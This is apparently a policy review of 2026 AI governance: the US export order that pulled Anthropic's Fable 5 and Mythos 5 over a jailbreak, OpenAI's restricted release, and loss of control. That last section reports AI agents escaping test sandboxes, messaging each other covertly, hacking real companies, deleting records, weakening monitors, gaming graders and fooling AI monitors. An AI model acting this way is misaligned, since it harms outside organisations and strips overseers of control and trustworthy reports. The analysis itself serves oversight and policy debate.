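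The companies had defended that research in their joint statement the day before the report appeared. They argued that people trust encryption because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

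Goldwasser's argument is strong if rivals are likely to find the weaknesses by themselves, but weaker if that would take them many more years, because American research might then create a secret that a spy could steal. A pause is also more useful while systems are moving to the new standards, since every month lets more of them finish. The first warning has already brought much of its benefit by starting that move. Further research to turn a known weakness into a practical attack would help defenders less and a thief more, so a narrow pause on that step would be easier to justify than a halt to all testing.

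VandeHei also reported that the NSA sometimes slows the release of models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the cooperation over encryption. If he is right, developers face much firmer control than the voluntary process in the June order suggests. A company that depends on the government for contracts and threat intelligence may find it hard to refuse a request, even when it legally can.

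## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic judged that it could manage the risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and launched both on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night, the US government had overruled the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

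### The launch and the warning

Anthropic said at the launch that models of Fable 5's class "present significant risks", and it based its case for releasing Fable 5 on new safeguards. When the model's filters detected a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

Outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak before the launch, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it could catch the people using them, so it began keeping 30 days of data from every user of the two models.

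Anthropic told government officials about the planned launch several times and they raised no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor, partly because of a dispute with the Defense Department over military use, and they got worse over access to Mythos Preview. The administration had approved a list of 111 recipients, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, who relay this from the Washington Post, add that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with such controls around the start of June,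 according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

The immediate cause was a warning from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning.

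### The order of 12 June

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to Anthropic's side, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat they did not describe. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor.

At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models without government approval. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Amodei realised that it meant taking the models offline for everyone, and he telephoned Lutnick that night. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

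Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another spoke of the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix.

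Anthropic said the episode was a misunderstanding. It knew about Amazon's finding before the government called, so it could have begun a fix earlier. But officials gave it a 90-minute deadline without describing the threat, so it had little time to find out what would satisfy them.

### The repairs

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan suggest that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, went through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA examined the company's first changes and said they were not good enough, and Anthropic then made more.

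The main change was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that in more than 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government "to address risks associated with the Covered Models", Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who are not supposed to have them. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

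Anthropic made several promises at the same time. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic made them in exchange for the withdrawal, and lists proactive work on security risks, help with standards for future models, and reports to the government on malicious activity. Anthropic describes its commitments as partly a continuation of previous work. They include giving the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assigning staff to work alongside the government's testers, and providing a share of its computing power for government research.

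### Two readings of one jailbreak

The government has not published its reasoning, so the right-hand column relies on what officials told reporters.

| | Anthropic | US officials |
|---|---|---|
| What the finding showed | A narrow bypass that gave access to routine defensive work | A weakness in the barrier between the public and Mythos-level hacking |
| What they compared it with | Results from other models already in public use | The full abilities of the underlying model |
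| The error they most wanted to avoid | Recalling a useful model over a minor flaw, which could set a precedent for the whole industry | Leaving a dangerous model in public use while its developer argued |
| What they wanted done | Repair the safeguards while the model stayed available | Withdraw the model, then repair it |

Anthropic has good evidence about the finding itself, since weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5's results. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A group of cybersecurity experts later made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. But Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, was incomplete. It mentioned only a few known, minor flaws, and Anthropic didn't mention the working exploit until 30 June.

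One official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. If the government judges models by that standard, what Fable 5 produced for Amazon matters less than what it might produce for someone who pushed the bypass further. Anthropic had encouraged this thinking in April by saying that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

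A minor jailbreak can be the first step towards a serious one, so the officials' worry on 12 June was reasonable, and testers could check it. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If CAISI meant the old safeguards as well, Amazon's finding had not exposed the general weakness that officials feared. CAISI could still have found the first repairs inadequate, because strong safeguards may let one technique through. The public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

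The jailbreak also does not explain the whole order. Anthropic had removed the hacking safeguards from Mythos 5 for its selected partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. And a rule against foreigners would not by itself stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak.

Both features make more sense if officials were also worried about who had access. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic's tests on weaker models do not address that concern, because a spy with access to Mythos would have its full hacking ability without any jailbreak. The company and the government were therefore arguing partly about different risks, and the letter did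 not specify which one Anthropic had to address.

### How an export letter became a recall

Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The government did not publish its letter or name the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. The Act governs "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

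Under the Act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity the department believes may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Commerce has used such letters fairly often to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Under a second rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

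The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. The rule about foreigners therefore worked as a product recall, as Lutnick intended. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Lawyers had several doubts about the order. An "is informed" letter usually concerns particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national, including citizens of America's closest allies. The power that Just Security describes concerns weapons of mass destruction, but the reported danger was hacking, so the government would have needed to connect the two or rely on another power.

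Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that Congress never designed these powers for AI systems open to the public, especially those that users reach only through an online interface. An exported chip physically leaves the country, but Fable 5 stays on the provider's servers while users send it requests and receive answers.

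The letter also raises a free speech question, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A free speech objection seems weaker for Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights secret. It would be stronger if the government tried to stop a developer from publishing weights.

Girnus noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the 1990s limits on strong encryption, generally failed. People could copy encryption software, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in one evening. A letter sent three days after the release of a downloadable model would have achieved much less. Such an order therefore works best against companies that keep control of their models, which are also the ones that can repair safeguards after release.

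The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's other policies. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced it would rescind Biden's AI export rule, calling it burdensome and bad for innovation. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government wanted to export advanced AI chips to China while keeping Britons from using the best American models. The letter's withdrawal after 18 days left the legal questions open.

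### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline, and had been showing the model to officials for about a month. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that the officials were concerned that advanced models could find software flaws that foreign armed forces or intelligence services could exploit.

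On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not such severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Publicly, the company said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

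OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But it said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI released it generally on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

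### Whether the voluntary scheme is now licensing

One person familiar with the June order told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would not dare to cross the White House. An administration official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

The White House rejected the description in July. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said of GPT-5.6 in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The official pointed out that Trump's 2 June order bars compulsory licensing.

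A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalizes it for acting without permission. By that definition, Anthropic was subject to licensing from 12 to 30 June. Lutnick wrote in his withdrawal notice that "a license is no longer required" for the two models. He had imposed the requirement under export law, which the June order did not change. The official's statement may therefore be accurate about the order and GPT-5.6, but it does not describe everything the government can do or has done.

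GPT-5.6 is a harder case because no published rule required OpenAI to wait. Yet the government made its request less than two weeks after forcing OpenAI's main rival to withdraw its best models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said the government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Even if nobody mentioned an export letter, OpenAI could reasonably have feared receiving one.

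"Licensing" still overstates what happened to OpenAI, which publicly criticised the arrangement and got its general release in under two weeks. OpenAI also had reasons of its own to cooperate, since a serious attack using GPT-5.6 would have been disastrous for the company if it had ignored a government warning. The licensing claim would be much stronger if the government had punished a developer for refusing a request, but no such case is public.

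Informal control is in some ways worse for a developer than a formal licence. A licensing law would normally state what an applicant has to show, how long the decision may take and where to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these rules in June, when the government's testing framework was still unfinished. Just Security warned that unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might be left with only private, one-off directives.

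### The case for acting first

Governments need a way to stop a product whose danger becomes clear only after release. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and an attacker could use a jailbreak long before a court or Congress considered it. No federal law provided for recalling AI models, so officials used an existing power. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

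Whether this argument justifies withdrawing a model depends partly on how long the withdrawal lasts, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose officials think there is a 2 per cent chance that a jailbreak leads to attacks costing $20 billion, and that withdrawing the model would prevent them. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million. If withdrawal costs the developer and its users $50 million a day, a three-day halt costs $150 million and is worth it. An 18-day halt costs $900 million and is worth it only if the officials put the chance of attacks above 4.5 per cent.

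Three days would often be enough to run the same tasks on other models, as Anthropic had partly done by the evening of 12 June. Reassuring results should lower the officials' estimate and would weaken the case for a longer halt, while alarming results would give the officials evidence to justify one.

Halting a model can also weaken security. The order cut off Anthropic's selected partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The danger officials saw in the model's hacking ability was a reason to limit access, but each day without it delayed repairs to software that attackers could exploit.

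### Legal standards for blocking a model

On the day of the order, Anthropic called for a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These principles do not specify how dangerous a model has to be before the government may block it.

On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how easily attackers could find and use a jailbreak, how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of attack it works for. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score close to zero for added ability. A shared scale would at least have given both sides the same questions to answer in June, but it would not have settled the dispute over Chinese access, because it measures only jailbreaks.

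In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

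The EU's code of practice instead holds developers to limits they set themselves.

| | What justifies blocking a model | Who decides | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter of June 2026 | A security concern that the government need not publish | Commerce Department | The developer, after the order takes effect |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court | The government |
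| EU code of practice | A risk above the developer's stated limits | The developer at first, with the European Commission able to enforce the AI Act | The developer, before release |

On the public evidence, the June order would almost certainly have failed the test in Anthropic's bill, because a bypass whose results weaker models can match is far from catastrophic. The test would work better for an extreme emergency, such as attackers using a jailbreak to shut down power grids.

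A requirement that the risk be imminent would work badly for dangers that develop slowly. Suppose tests show that a new model could help a trained team create a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of a team that is trying. A judge might agree that the risk was catastrophic and still find that it was not imminent, because any attack would take months to prepare. Yet the government could do most to prevent the attack by acting before the model's release.

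Developers act on much weaker evidence, and have added safeguards when they could no longer rule out a danger. There is some reason to require stronger evidence from governments, because officials who could block a model on suspicion alone might use that power against a company they disliked. Some observers suspected this in June because of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. A requirement to prove imminent catastrophe protects companies from that abuse, but it leaves the public exposed to most of the risks that the companies' own frameworks describe.

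A law could avoid much of this problem by treating a short halt differently from a long one. It might let the government suspend a model for a few days on reasonable suspicion, if it gave the developer written reasons. To extend the suspension, the government would have to persuade a court that the risk was serious enough, given the likelihood and scale of harm, but it would not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Under such a rule, Commerce could still have acted on the night of 12 June, but it would have had to tell Anthropic whether it objected to the jailbreak, to foreign access or to both, and defend that reason within days.

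## Loss of control and automated AI research

The June order dealt with people who might misuse a model. A month later, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without being told to. Developers and American security agencies have differed most over this kind of danger.

### Three problems under one name

People use "loss of control" for at least three problems, the simplest of which is malfunction. For example, a targeting system that marks buses as tanks is malfunctioning, and its operators can correct it or switch it off.

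A system can also work skilfully towards something its users did not want, or use means they would have forbidden. Developers call this misalignment, and it is harder to correct than a malfunction because the system may use the same skill to get around the people and tools that monitor it.

Automated AI research can cause problems even if every system does exactly what its users ask. If AI speeds up the development of new models, people have less time to examine each one and will probably leave more of that work to AI. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better versions of themselves with little human help.

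In the strict sense, people have lost control only when they have no clear way to regain it. None of the three problems is a loss of control by itself, but each could lead to one. The main American policy documents cover the three problems very unevenly.

| Document | Malfunction | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (2024, since rescinded) | Minimum practices for the government's own systems | Voluntary tests for malicious autonomous behaviour | Voluntary tests for automated development of dangerous models |
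| AI Action Plan (2025) | Research recommended | Research recommended | Not covered |
| Order 14409 (2026) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Government systems only | Government systems only | Not covered |

NSPM-11 requires controllability, so officers must be able to monitor and correct the AI they use. This requirement would help with the mislabelled buses, but it does not apply to models that developers run internally. Assessments under Order 14409 measure hacking ability, which an agent may need to break out of a test, but not whether it is inclined to try.

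Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, both mention loss of control.

### The OpenAI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and tried to cut them off from the internet. The agents got out anyway, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that some tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

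The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents that should have worked separately had found a way to leave each other messages and began to divide up the work. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they thought the grading software would require more. It did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

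The messages also led some agents to stop working on their own tasks and start collecting access and information for the group. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm outside systems without permission, but another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI had some warning. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month one of the company's teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

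OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Forlini (2026) covered their report for Fortune.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth, from January. An outside company had built all the tests. In each, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

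Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. An automated label in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also attributed them to malfunction. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its initial assessment and called the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

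In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. To test whether the model really believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic restarted it from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

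Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. That may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

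In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30 per cent of the time. This is an improvement, but the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the experiment cannot establish what they would do to a real company.

Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated, hidden evidence or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's incident was closer to the loss of control that developers fear, because some of its agents had drifted from their tasks. Neither company lost control in the strict sense, since both could still stop the tests.

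Other incidents were less closely related to hacking tests. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed a case in which agents doing web research took over a little-known German wiki and left about 18,000 posts there to communicate with one another. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

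### Why testing missed it

Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. For example, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's pre-release checks did not indicate that anything this severe was likely. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

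Flawed training is one likely cause. Developers train models partly by giving them tasks and rewarding whatever scores well. If a task is impossible or its grading is faulty, a model may learn that cheating is rewarded. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model without this training did not behave as badly.

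This is good evidence that cheating in training can produce dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic does not think it is the only cause. It also suggests that the problem is partly one of quality control. When Anthropic stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about bad tasks as false alarms.

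Developers also use AI to monitor AI, because people cannot read everything that thousands of agents do. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on its internal platform, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). But the monitors can be fooled, and one of Anthropic's would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning misled it into treating the target as a simulation.

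UK AISI found something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 per cent when it could also see the written reasoning, possibly because the reasoning contained excuses as well as evidence. In 85 per cent of runs, Astra also suspected that it was being tested, so good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

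### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most detailed figures on automated research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The November update, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), measured how often agents finish tasks without help.

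| Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23 per cent (March) | 46 per cent (October) |
| OpenAI tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed unaided | 13 per cent (March) | 35 per cent (October) |
| Days of agent work for each day of human work at OpenAI | About half a day | Nearly six days |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI | Under 1 per cent (February) | 26 per cent (August) |

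The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models, and nobody has audited any of these figures.

Even accurate figures of this kind are a poor guide to the pace of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on tasks that agents can attempt and 50 on choosing ideas and waiting for computers. If agents instantly finish 46 per cent of the work they can attempt, those tasks take 27 days instead of 50. The project then takes 27 + 50 = 77 days, which is about 1.3 times as fast. Agents that never failed could only double the pace, because the other 50 days would remain.

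In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

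The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI had become essential to keeping progress on its earlier trend, or if much had changed since the October data. But the interview is weaker evidence about acceleration than the October report, which gave measurements.

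METR, by contrast, used internal company data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before, ai-monitor reports. That is close to the doubling specified in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met that threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its models to reach that level.

Overall, there is strong evidence that AI now does a large share of the work at leading developers. It is less certain whether AI has made progress much faster, because computing power has also grown and companies measure progress differently. OpenAI wants developers to publish common indicators and thinks the law should require it. These would make it easier to tell whether Google DeepMind is progressing differently from its rivals or only measuring progress differently.

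### Responses in Washington, London and Brussels

The Washington Examiner reported that members of Congress expressed alarm at the Hugging Face break-in and that the White House followed the case. But the federal testing process was poorly suited to it. The June order ties review to a model's release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so that model might never have been reviewed. The agents did the damage during a type of test meant to make a later release safe.

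California took the firmest action in the United States. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after an incident. UK AISI had itself reported an incident a month earlier. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. Government testers can therefore cause the kind of accident they exist to prevent, so they need containment as good as a developer's.

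The European Commission has more legal power but may have trouble using it. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act does not apply to models at the stage when developers run them with the fewest safeguards.

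### The case for doubt

Sceptics are right that nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in the strict sense. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by the blogger miclchen, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk. The worst incidents since then happened in tests where models were told to hack and had their safeguards removed. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

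The best reply is that developers cannot avoid these conditions, because they have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they run such tests thousands of times. The German wiki and the weakened monitoring also arose from more ordinary work. The incidents show that models will enter real systems without permission, which until 2026 was mostly a prediction, though they do not prove that a catastrophe is likely. An agency that discounts laboratory evidence should give more weight to a break-in at a real company.

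Governments can deter foreign states with threats and criminals with arrest, but they cannot deter an AI agent. This is a good reason not to treat loss of control as another form of espionage. Governments can still prepare for it, as they do for reactor accidents and epidemics, which nobody can deter either. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, proposes the same approach for AI, with plans to contain a system that has escaped and to make infrastructure resilient enough to limit the damage.

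Some of the agencies' existing methods would also help. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats the problem as one of "indications and warning", the intelligence practice of watching for early signs of an attack. OpenAI's agents left such signs for two months. To Hugging Face, the break-in was simply a cyberattack, and for at least four days after the company disclosed it, nobody publicly identified the attacker as an AI system acting without orders. Cyber defence agencies will have to respond to such attacks whether or not their policies mention loss of control.

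The suspicion that developers exaggerate is partly justified. A claim that AI is speeding up a company's research may attract investors, and outsiders cannot easily check it, so the figures on automated research deserve caution. The incident reports are harder to dismiss as advertising. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, outside researchers investigated it, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit. Anthropic's second report was more damaging to the company than its first. Google DeepMind reported that AI had not sped up its progress, which it would have had little reason to do if developers were only looking for publicity.

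### Burnham's proposal and a common scale

Governments began to move towards the developers' view in November. On 29 November Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. The institute thought AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but was highly uncertain about this. The letter links two of the three problems, since automated research would be much less dangerous if developers could reliably align the models that do it.

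Burnham published the letter the next day and told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
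- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain will seek agreement on these as a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

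The proposal covers both misalignment and automated research, which no American directive since NSM-25 has done. But the principle that humans must keep control does not specify when a developer must stop. Anthropic could say that people still control its research because they supervise the 26 per cent that AI leads. The standards will need to specify how much a person must understand and approve before that supervision counts as control. They must also cover models that companies use only internally, or they would not apply to the July incident.

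*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from the same month, puts loss of control on the same scale as other hazards. This would let officials in Washington compare hacking with other dangers, but it would not resolve the disagreement over weak evidence. Two officials could still rate an escaped test agent differently, one by the damage it did and the other by what a more capable agent might do. A good scale would therefore record actual harm, potential harm and the quality of the evidence separately.

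### Whether slowing down helps

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the July incident. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, which gives its staff some time to find problems before they use the model to help build its successor.

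The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026), or about one day for every 17 days of delay. The delay still gives Anthropic six weeks to repair its own systems, and a safer model in January would be worth having even if the rest of the industry had not slowed at all.

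OpenAI's experience in August suggests that one reason such delays achieve so little is that researchers shift the freed computing power to other projects. When the company restricted work on its unfinished Astra model, the computing power used for reward-based training of this kind of model fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, and their extra use made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

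Anthropic supports a pause that several companies join and outsiders can verify. Such an agreement would stop rivals from catching up while a careful company waited, which is the problem Anthropic cited when it withdrew its earlier promise to pause alone. But if the agreement covered only the largest training runs, companies could use their computers for smaller experiments and automated research during the pause. Inspectors would have to check what the computers were being used for, as well as whether companies were training the models they had agreed not to train.

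## Suppliers that set limits and adversaries that steal models

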